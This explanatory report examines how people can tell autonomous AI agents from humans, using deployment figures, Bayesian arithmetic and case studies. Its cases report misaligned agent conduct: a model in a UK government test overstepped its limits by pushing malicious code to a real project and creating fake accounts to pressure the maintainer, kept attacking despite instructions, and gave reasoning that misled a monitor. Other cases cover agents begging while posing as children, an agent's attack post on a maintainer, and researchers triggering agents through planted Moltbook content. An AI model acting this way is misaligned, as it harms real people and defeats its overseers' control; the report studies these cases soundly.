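# Detecting Autonomous AI Agents Among Millions of Human Users

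## The problem and its terms

Detecting autonomous AI agents means working out whether an AI system or a person is behind a message, a website visit or an account. Websites have dealt with automated visitors for decades, but most of those followed a fixed script. Since the autumn of 2026, large companies have sold the general public agents that write emails, fill in forms and buy things without waiting for an instruction each time. These agents may write to people who have never heard of them, often from a real person's account, and they operate among millions of people doing the same things by hand.

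### What an autonomous agent is

An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one, though no definition is generally accepted. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which emphasises that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The survey lists five properties that are matters of degree: autonomy, interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, is stricter, requiring a language model that keeps a persistent state, plans in several steps, calls outside tools and can act "without per-step human approval". The last condition matters most for detection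 because it separates an agent from a program that a person is operating by hand.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how autonomous agents work. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with six agents and tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that anyone can install. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, but OpenClaw runs it in a loop that lets it act. The program gives the model its standing instructions, stored notes and the latest messages. The model's output names an action, such as sending an email or running a command, and OpenClaw carries it out and feeds back the result. The agent's memory consists of ordinary text files, including a profile of the user, long-term notes and a daily log. The agent can rewrite all of these files, including its own instructions. Each agent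 was also on Discord, a chat service, and the researchers encouraged the agents to open their own email accounts, which took a good deal of human help.

Unlike a chatbot, an OpenClaw agent can act without waiting for a message, because it runs on a schedule. By default, OpenClaw wakes the model every 30 minutes and instructs it to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code, which the program discards. Otherwise the agent may answer an email, run a script or message its user. Operators can also set jobs for particular times, such as a briefing at seven each morning. Because the agent wakes by itself, it can make a first contact, meaning an interaction that it starts without anyone having addressed it.

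Shapira and colleagues report that people initiated most of the agents' actions, and that the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even after being told to work independently. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, so a person had to notice and restart them. The study, from February 2026, used a hobbyists' tool with known bugs, so it is poor evidence of how commercial agents behave at the end of 2026. But it does show that we can't infer from the label "agent" how much a person was directing the system.

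*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) explains why the label cannot settle this. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to operate without its user. It then describes one example agent, with the same abilities and the same request, at five levels that differ only in the user's role. Autonomy therefore depends on how someone has set up the software, and it can change from one action to the next. An agent that must wait for approval before sending an email is not acting autonomously when it sends one, but the same software is if its owner later removes that rule.

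The operator is the person or organisation that started the agent. A delegated agent is one that acts for a known person, often through that person's own accounts.

### How common agents are

Two products brought delegated agents to a mass market in September 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September for adults in the United States. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), the agent runs on its own virtual machine, takes messages through its app or WhatsApp, and can send email, open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, described in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". Keverenge (2026) reported at the launch, in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, that each Dot has its own cloud computer with a browser, and that plugins connect it to over 4,000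 apps.

At first Dots came only with expensive plans. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month and to Europe. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user lets them access. They can now also sign in to websites with passwords from the user's password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature still need the user's approval. Keverenge reports that a Dot uses read-only tools for unprompted background research, that owners can block particular actions, and that owners must do jobs such as changing a password themselves.

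In *OpenAI connects the Dots*, the technology columnist Newton (2026) described the launch of Dots after limited testing. According to a summary of the column, *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the Dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's calendar, answered a bookkeeper's questions, helped complete an insurance broker's form and, with permission, emailed Newton's speaking agent. Newton estimated that it saved about two hours of work for 15 minutes of effort. Detection is a practical question for the people on the other end of these tasks.

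More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is roughly one in forty of the two countries' some 380 million inhabitants. Regular use is lower. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, citing Meta's internal data, reported that just over 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week a few weeks after the launch.

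Larger totals have been reported for agents that people run themselves, but they are harder to interpret. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week, according to Krebs on Security (2026), and Shapira and colleagues give 2.6 million for its first weeks. Because the site is meant for agents, these totals show how easily operators can register agents in bulk, but they are little evidence of how many agents are active among human users.

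None of these figures measures prevalence, the share of accounts or interactions that belong to agents (also called the base rate). Ten million Muse accounts could send few messages or many, depending on what their owners ask for. There are enough agents that an ordinary person may meet one, but how often that happens is unknown.

### The difference from Turing's test

The best-known version of the question is the "imitation game" that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator questions a person and a computer, both out of sight, and must decide which is the computer. In *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, Collins (2026) argues that people now take such tests constantly, whenever they wonder whether a profile is real or whether the voice on the telephone is their son's. The essay draws on thousands of Reddit posts about work, teaching and dating, including lecturers' complaints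 about AI-generated emails from students. Collins describes people's position convincingly, but the conditions of the test have changed, mostly to the observer's disadvantage.

In Turing's test, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two hidden participants is a machine, so a random guess is right half the time. The interrogator's only task is to work out which one, so being suspicious takes no time away from other work. A bookkeeper who receives a routine email reply has not been told that the sender might be a machine. Most people in that position will never wonder, and anyone who stopped to consider it for every email would get little else done.

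The interrogator also chooses the questions and can press on a weak answer. When an agent makes first contact, the agent or its operator decides whom to write to, what to write about, when to write and when to stop. The agent may therefore never enter the kind of exchange that would expose it.

The interrogator in Turing's test also compares two candidates side by side, and one of them is trying to help. Collins recounts a reading by the philosopher Susan Sterrett, who points out that Turing's paper opens with a game between a man and a woman in which one player tries to mislead the interrogator and the other tries to help. Online, there are millions of candidates, the interrogator has no human beside the suspect for comparison, and the humans have no duty to help. Some are terse, paste in stock phrases, or take offence at the question.

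A delegated agent may not be trying to pass for human, as the machine in Turing's game is. Its task may be simply to answer a bookkeeper. If it writes from its owner's address, the bookkeeper will probably take it for the owner, although nobody has lied. Collins borrows the media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception" for something close to this. The term covers the humanised voices of assistants such as Alexa, where no one intends a fraud.

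Everyday observers have some advantages over the interrogator in Turing's test, who has only typed answers. They can telephone the supposed sender, wait a month, or look at records of how an account behaves. Even so, laboratory tests of whether people can pick out a language model in conversation are in most respects easier for the observer than ordinary life.

### Presence, number and identity

The question "Can anyone detect the agents?" combines three questions: whether any agents are present, how many there are, and which accounts are agents. An observer may be able to answer one of these but not the other two.

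Imagine a gardening forum with 1,000 accounts.

- **Presence alone.** An operator proves to the moderators, on a promise of anonymity, that an agent has been posting there for a week. The moderators now know that the forum has at least one. They do not know whether it has two or two hundred, or under which names.
- **Number alone.** On another occasion the moderators draw 100 accounts at random and meet each holder in person, and all of them turn out to write their own posts. If 30 or more of the 1,000 accounts were agents, a draw that missed every one would come up less than one time in twenty, so the number is very probably below 30. It may also be zero. The moderators have a useful ceiling on the number, and still cannot say whether any agent is present or which account to suspect.
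- **Identity alone.** A member who has doubts about one account rings its holder, a cousin, and learns that the cousin typed every word. That settles the matter for one account and leaves the other 999 as they were.

The questions overlap, since anyone who correctly names an agent has also shown that one is present, but they call for different evidence. A random sample is the best way to estimate the number of agents, but it is nearly useless for finding a rare individual. A confession shows that an agent is present but gives no idea how many there are. The answers also matter to different people. A regulator who wants to know whether a platform has a problem can work with a number, but somebody deciding whether to answer a message needs to know whether the sender is an agent, which even a good estimate for the whole platform can't establish.

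Classifying an account correctly may not reveal who is operating it. Krebs on Security reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. An outsider who gets in through one of these pages can write to the owner's contacts using the owner's agent. Someone who correctly identified the account as a delegated agent would then be wrong to assume that the owner was directing it.

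### What each observer sees

An observer is whoever is trying to detect the agent, and detection depends heavily on the observer's position. For example, a delegated agent might email a radio producer to turn down an invitation, then sign in to a railway's website to change its owner's ticket.

The producer who receives the message sees one exchange, with an address, some wording and a time of arrival. The address is genuine. The producer can reply with a question, which the other observers can't easily do, but has no earlier messages to compare this one with unless they and the sender have corresponded before.

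The railway can observe only one session on its website, through the sign-in, the order of pages, the pointer movements and the machine's network address. It knows nothing about the email. It can interrupt the session with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle intended to stop programs. The password is correct because the owner handed it over.

A platform, such as an email provider or a social network, can see an account's history: when it is active, whom it writes to, and which side began each conversation. The platform can therefore treat many small events as linked interactions, meaning interactions that the observer knows come from one source, and combine the evidence from them. But the history can also be misleading. If a person opened the account ten years ago and connected an agent last week, nearly all the recorded activity is human.

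An AI developer sees the logs of models that run on its own systems. In a set-up like that of Shapira and colleagues, a full record would include the instructions, each tool call, and even the half-hourly wake-ups that led to nothing and left no trace anywhere else. A developer with such a record hardly has to infer that an agent is at work. But the developer receives no logs when an operator downloads a model and runs it on private machines. This is possible with Kimi K2.5, which four of the six agents in that study used, because anyone can download its weights.

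One company can hold two of these positions. Meta, for example, runs Muse as well as Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Usually, though, the observer who has the question doesn't have the best evidence. The producer wants to know who wrote the email, but the record that would show this belongs to a company the producer has no dealings with.

### Weighing a piece of evidence

Outside the developer's logs, evidence of whether a sender is a human or an AI agent is nearly always probabilistic. Both write odd phrases and reply at four in the morning, though each of these behaviors is more typical of one than the other. Three quantities describe how good such evidence is.

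The hit rate is the share of agents that a test flags as agents, and the false positive rate is the share of humans that it flags. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it from an agent divided by the probability of seeing it from a human. For a flag from a test, this equals the hit rate divided by the false positive rate. If a test flags 90 per cent of agents and 5 per cent of humans, a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18.

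A flag from that test does not make it 90 per cent likely that the account is an agent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the right figure, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In Turing's game, the odds that a given candidate is the machine start at 1 to 1. A flag from the test raises them to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. On a site where one account in a hundred belongs to an agent, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same flag raises them to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15 per cent. Among 10,000 accounts on that site, the test flags 90 of the 100 agents and 495 of the 9,900 humans, so 90 of the 585 flagged accounts are agents. The test has the same error rates in both settings, so the gap between 95 and 15 per cent comes entirely from the prevalence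 of agents, and it widens as agents become rarer.

A test that is a bad basis for accusing people can still be quite good at clearing them. The test passes 10 per cent of agents and 95 per cent of humans, a likelihood ratio of about 0.105, so on the same site an account that passes has odds of roughly 1 to 940 of being an agent.

The calculation assumes that the hit rate and false positive rate, measured on a particular set of agents and people, also hold for the ones the observer will meet. It also requires at least a rough estimate of prevalence, the share of accounts that are agents. Without one, an observer can still say that a flag multiplies by 18 the odds that an account is an agent, but cannot say what the resulting odds are, and so cannot judge a single account.

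## Agents that make first contact and how they came to light

Several agents that wrote to strangers are now on public record, and some of the cases are well documented. These cases can help show how such agents behave and how people recognise them, but how well they represent other agents depends on how each one came to light. An agent or its operator may disclose that it is an AI, someone able to monitor its activity may notice, or a stranger may work it out unaided.

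### Emails from self-declared agents

On 2 September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published two unsolicited emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender of the first, which signed itself Tenner, began by saying it was "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one" (Claude is the AI company Anthropic's model). Tenner said its assignment was to raise the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet from $4.75 to $10 within 24 hours, with a server and a limited budget for running the model.

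Tenner also listed three rules it had been given: not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity verification, and never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. An agent could obey all three without disclosing that it was an AI until someone asked. But later in the same email, Tenner wrote that it declared itself an AI in the first line of everything it posted, and called this one of its three rules. Either the list is incomplete or Tenner misdescribed its instructions. Schneier could not tell which from the email, because the operator holds the instructions.

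Most of the email was about the obstacles Tenner had met. In twenty hours, no site had blocked it by checking its identity, because CAPTCHAs, distrust of its network address, and minimum account ages had stopped it earlier. One forum deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old. Tenner complained that sites refused bots in the same way whether or not they declared themselves. If so, these defences can keep an agent out without anyone identifying it as one.

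The second email reported a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of 257 sites that required a written application, eight had forms containing an instruction meant for a language model rather than a person. The sender stated only in the email's closing paragraph that it was an autonomous AI agent.

Schneier's main evidence that AI agents wrote these emails is the senders' own claim to be AI agents. When a commenter suggested that a person might be pretending to be an autonomous AI, Schneier answered "Possibly", and added that both messages "read like AI speak". That impression fits the senders' claim, but he formed it about messages that already included the claim, so it hardly tests whether a reader would have recognized the senders as AI without being told.

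Henry Shevlin received an earlier email in late February 2026, with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". Shevlin is a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who studies whether AI systems can be conscious. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, the email discussed one of his recent papers. In the second paragraph, the writer identified itself as Claude Sonnet, running as an autonomous agent with memory that lasted between sessions. In a post on X quoted by Futurism, Shevlin said an AI had written "to say my work is relevant to questions it personally faces".

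Most of a month passed before Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford University, came forward on X as the agent's operator. Yue had built the agent in 306 lines of code, given it memory, web access and a limited credit balance, and told it to decide for itself what to do. It read philosophy papers and emailed three researchers. Shevlin replied, but the other two, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did not.

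Shevlin had no chance to question the agent because it never read his reply. Yue told Fast Company that an error may have been the cause, while *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent had reached the limit on how much text it could process. For nearly a month, the email itself was the only direct evidence that an AI had written it.

Other agents saw Shevlin's post and wrote with follow-up questions. The Tom's Guide article *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own*, relaying a New York Times report, describes a similar email to Cameron Berg, who had published a paper on language models' reports of subjective experience. That agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and used the name "Isabella Cognita".

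Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, seems to have relied on behaviour instead. Shane received six emails within a minute, remarked that people don't usually do that, and attributed the pace to an AI agent. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because ordinary mailing software can send emails just as quickly. Judging by speed would also miss an agent that sent one email and waited for an answer, as Yue's did with Shevlin.

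### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In all these emails except perhaps Shane's, the recipient had little to detect because the agent declared itself an AI. Researchers at the University of Zurich hid their use of AI on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025 they posted AI-generated replies from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members. The invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

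The AI news site The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which posters award to comments that have changed or seriously challenged their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. A delta suggests that the poster read the comment with some care, though it does not show that they considered whether the writer was human.

The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so these agents were not fully autonomous. But the review doesn't help someone reading the forum, who sees the same text under the same invented name whether or not a researcher approved it.

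Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers had created, according to a copy of the 404 Media article on Administrata. A shadowbanned account can go on posting, but nobody else sees its posts. The filters were looking for spam, and an account's posting pattern or network address can trigger them whether a person or an AI wrote its comments, so 21 in 34 (62 per cent) isn't a detection rate for AI accounts. The figure also comes without a false positive rate, so it can't show how much more often the filters restrict AI accounts than human ones. The word "eventually" also leaves it unclear how many comments each account had made by then.

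The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, not from the shadowbans. The researchers sent them a notice as "part of a disclosure step" in the study, Ho (2025) reported. About a month after the posting ended, the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million members in an announcement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer wrote that neither the company nor the moderators had known of the work beforehand, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned all the accounts involved and promised to improve its detection of inauthentic content.

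Some members may well have suspected individual comments, but the moderators learned only from the researchers' notice that there had been an experiment, who had run it and which accounts it had used. An operator who was not doing academic research would have had no disclosure step.

### The fake accounts in a UK government test

In July 2026 an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented human identities that its operator, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had not asked for. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, had set the agent a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network.

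AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity, so that it could measure the most the models could do. The instructions for some runs also mistakenly ruled out the intended route to the data. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that this made the task very hard, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. The mistake only partly explains why agents broke out of the intended scope, since AISI's *Incident Report* notes that they also did so in some runs where the instructions were correct.

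In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project whose developers had no connection with the test. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations. These figures come from a difficult task with safeguards removed, so they can't be read as a rate for agents in ordinary use.

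The activity began on 25 July and came to light on 28 July, when AISI's general network security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then read the agent's records and found the code it had submitted. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time.

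The maintainer recognised that the code was malicious, somebody challenged the submission in public, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI lists "caution around AI-generated code" among the things that prevented worse outcomes, so some of these people may have suspected that an AI had written it. But AISI's report does not describe anyone recognising that the accounts belonged to an agent. AISI later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify the users the model had contacted.

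The maintainer needed to know whether the code was safe, and could find out by examining it. This is easy to confuse with the separate question of who or what was behind the accounts. Careful review would have given the same answer if a human criminal had submitted the code, so it protected the project even if nobody had correctly identified the submitter.

The agent made a detection error of its own. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent partly because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues judged the file equally compatible with both explanations, so it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should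 not have changed the odds.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The agents that wrote to Schneier and Shevlin came to light through disclosure, as did the Zurich accounts. Mythos 5 came to light through monitoring. Shane came closest to detecting an agent as a stranger, inferring one from six emails in a minute, but no operator has confirmed it. The operator of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an angry post about a software maintainer who had blocked it, is known only because someone came forward to claim the role.

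The cases are therefore a biased sample. An agent that says it is an AI can enter the public record as soon as one recipient mentions it, while one that doesn't say so gets there only if its operator confesses, someone with access to the logs checks them, or a recipient suspects it and shows that the suspicion is right.

Suppose the record contains ten agents, nine that declared themselves and one that did not. If one in ten agents of each kind becomes known, the full population is 90 declared agents and 10 silent ones. If one in ten declared agents becomes known but only one in a thousand silent ones, the population is 90 declared agents and 1,000 silent ones. The same record fits both populations, so an observer can't tell them apart without knowing how often silent agents come to light. The known cases can't provide that rate because they leave out the agents that were never discovered.

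The choice of recipients adds to the bias. Schneier has a widely read blog, and Shevlin posted about the email on social media. Yue's agent sent similar messages to two other researchers, who did not write back. If it had written only to them, the case might never have become public. The cases also influence one another, since Shevlin's post attracted further agents. Several agents wrote to consciousness researchers, but this may reflect who publicises such emails and which agents read about them as much as what agents generally tend to do.

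Monitoring is limited in a different way, because it covers only the systems that someone is watching. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says of AISI's test and earlier incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

Developers and testers have searched their old records on a large scale. AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet during tests. It had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and the review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is useful evidence about Anthropic's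 own transcripts, but not about agents that people run at home on downloaded models.

Automated review can also fail on records it does cover, for example when a monitor accepts a false justification for an action. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of those earlier incidents, because the model's written reasoning falsely justified what it was doing.

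The sample doesn't show whether silent agents are common or very rare. It also doesn't show that agents usually announce themselves, or that people usually recognise the ones that don't.

### Whether operators have a reason to hide their agents

There is a sensible argument that few people want to run a silent agent, which would make such agents a minor concern. Concealment takes effort, and most tasks don't benefit from it. Someone who uses an agent to answer a bookkeeper wants the bookkeeper to have the answer. A student who builds an agent to see what it will do has no obvious motive for disguising it, and may enjoy the attention when people notice it. On this view, self-declared agents are typical, and the Zurich experiment is an exception because telling people about the AI would have spoiled the measurement.

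The argument is plausible about motives, but the known cases can't confirm it, because agents that declare themselves are the ones most likely to become known. This applies to the three agents that declared themselves to Schneier and Shevlin.

It also assumes too readily that an agent will be visible if its operator has no reason to hide it. An operator has to set up an agent to disclose that it is an AI, for example by adding an instruction or a line at the foot of each email. Otherwise the agent may well not mention it, particularly when it writes from its owner's address. Tenner's three rules, as listed, would have allowed this. So even if every operator were honest, recipients could still mistake a great many agents for people.

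Some operators have a motive to hide that their agents are AI. Tenner argued that sites create this motive when they turn away declared bots, since "every incentive in that design points toward concealment". Money is another motive. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reported that agents were begging people for $20 and saying they would be shut down without it, in some cases while pretending to be children. The threat of a shutdown makes sense only if the reader knows that an AI is asking, though posing as a child presumably works better if the reader doesn't know.

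The AISI incident is a harder case for the argument because the operator's motives did not determine what the agent did. AISI did not want to deceive the maintainer and never instructed the model to deceive anyone. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) treats the episode as an alignment failure, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits.

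Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions, although when asked directly it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

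Those results come from one model pursuing one kind of task, and they concern an order not to attack rather than an order to disclose. Still, they show that an agent may not follow its operator's instructions. Constantin reports that newer Anthropic models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from the newer Opus 5.5 in their version, but they think the improvement may be partly because that model more often reasons that it might be under evaluation.

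## Telling an autonomous agent from one directed by a person

By mid-March 2026, Wikipedia's editors had blocked an AI agent called Tom. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosophical study of agents' writing, quotes Tom's blog on what the editors had asked it: "Is there a human behind this, and if so, who are they?" The editors already suspected that Tom was a bot, but they wanted to know whether a person was directing it, because that affects who is responsible for the edits.

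### Degrees of human direction

Producing a post involves several tasks, which a person and an AI system can divide in different ways, so "human or AI" is too coarse a question.

| Arrangement | Who decides what to post and when | Who writes the words | Who sends them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writing alone | The person | The person | The person |
| A person editing AI text | The person | AI, then the person | The person |
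| An agent told what to post | The person | AI | AI |
| An agent given only a goal | AI, within its instructions | AI | AI |
| A person posing as an agent | The person | The person, or AI at the person's request | The person, or a script |

Accounts fall on a scale from a person writing alone to an agent given only a goal, with the person doing less at each step. Someone posing as an agent belongs near the human end, even though the account is labeled as an agent. The Zurich researchers did the reverse on Reddit, posting AI-written comments under human names.

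The text of a post isn't enough to determine how much a person directed the agent that wrote it. Even a perfect detector of AI writing would produce much the same result whether the agent was following an order or had chosen its own subject. Typing and browser signals may show that software entered the text, but not who wanted it there.

Even an agent given only a goal follows instructions that a person wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study of the agents' discussion site Moltbook, points out that operators write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It describes the result as "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". But these files can leave many decisions to the agent. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints the rules for a Moltbook agent called Maverick, which include "Act on your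 own judgment. Do not wait for human input." Although a person wrote that rule, Maverick still counts as autonomous because nobody approves each post.

Owners also keep adjusting their agents. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents and surveyed 53. About 94 per cent of those surveyed had changed their agent's set-up, and roughly two-thirds did so at least weekly. One interviewee noticed that his agent was "always responding to the same stuff" and widened its subject from food affordability to finance. He chose the new subject, but the agent could still choose the wording and timing of its posts. The survey covered owners of unusually distinctive agents, and fewer than one in five of those invited gave a usable response, so typical owners may well intervene less.

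The person directing an agent may not be its owner. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how security researchers used content on Moltbook to trigger more than 1,000 agent endpoints in over 70 countries. The agents read the content on their scheduled visits and acted on it. The researchers only had them send a harmless signal, but an attacker could have asked for something worse. If asked, the agents' owners could honestly deny ordering the action, even though a person had ordered it.

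### The MJ Rathbun case

MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent that offered code changes to open-source projects on GitHub. In February 2026 it submitted one to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteer maintainers, rejected it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and that the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. An 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh then appeared on the agent's blog.

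People soon agreed that an AI had written the text, but they argued about whether a person had asked for it. After six days the operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator said they had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders and blog about its work. They said they had also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. If so, even an AI developer with complete logs of its own models would have seen only part of the agent's activity.

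The operator said they gave the agent very little guidance, mostly in messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not instructed it to attack Shambaugh and had not reviewed the post before it appeared. Between those two denials is the sentence that bears most directly on whether a person directed the agent, and as printed it reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that the operator left out a "not" and meant the opposite, and Shambaugh takes the statement as a denial.

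Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave his odds for each:

- 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator instructing or approving it;
- 20 per cent that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it;
- 5 per cent that there was no agent, and a person wrote the post or produced it by hand with a chatbot.

Shambaugh based his case for the autonomous explanation partly on the agent's public GitHub activity, which showed it working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this run. The agent had researched and written posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than he thought a person could, and they contained obvious factual errors of the kind that language models make. Their dashes, bold type, headings and short leading questions also suggested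 an AI. The operator's statement, by contrast, rambled and had spelling mistakes. It used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests that somebody had pasted the statement from a word processor.

He also thought trolling was an unlikely motive for a person directing the agent, because the agent later apologised and attacked nobody else. The attack stayed online after the apology, as if nobody were monitoring the blog.

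The argument for a directed attack is mostly that nobody can rule it out. The anonymous operator might have invented their statement and the configuration they published with it. They could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story spreading. The operator would have had a financial motive if they had created it, but Shambaugh thinks outsiders were more likely responsible. In favor of the remaining possibility, a human pretending to be an AI, he noted that no such attack had happened before and that a study had found many people posing as agents on Moltbook.

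Hardly anyone can work for 59 hours without a break, so the physical evidence is strong against a lone human writer, but it does little to distinguish an autonomous agent from one directed by a person. An agent left running for three days would leave the same record whether or not its operator sent it one instruction in the eighth hour, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is close to 1. Writing style does just as little to separate them, because a language model writes in its usual manner even when a person requests the post. The evidence for autonomy over direction is the operator's word and some inferences about motive. Odds of nearly four to one are a fair personal judgement on that basis, but no measurement supports them.

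The operator's account also did not establish why the agent was combative. Its personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down" and described it as a "scientific programming God". Shambaugh thought some lines, including a misspelled one, sounded human and others looked like AI writing. The file could contain both, because OpenClaw's standard version invites the agent to revise it. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several lines and the agent edited and added others. Only a dated history of the file could confirm this, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward.

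The agent's own account did not help. In a GitHub comment, it said it had been told after the incident to stop arguing with maintainers, but it also seemed to say it had given the order itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against giving it much weight.

He argues that whether a person directed the agent matters less than people think, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is true for the target. But anyone trying to learn how often agents do such things undirected has to decide whether to count this case, and there isn't enough public evidence to decide.

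### Li's timing test on Moltbook

On Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, observers want to find the humans among the agents, the reverse of the usual problem. Posts about machine consciousness, a crab-themed religion and the obsolescence of humanity soon made headlines as signs of what agents do when left alone. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examines whether people were behind these posts. There was good reason to suspect they were, because the security company Wiz had found that the site's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and a badly secured database had allowed outsiders to post as any agent.

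Li's test uses OpenClaw's scheduled wake-ups. Moltbook's instruction file told agents to wait at least four hours between visits, and an agent may or may not post on each visit. An owner can interrupt this schedule by telling the agent to post immediately. Li therefore took regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human influence.

The measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation:

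coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

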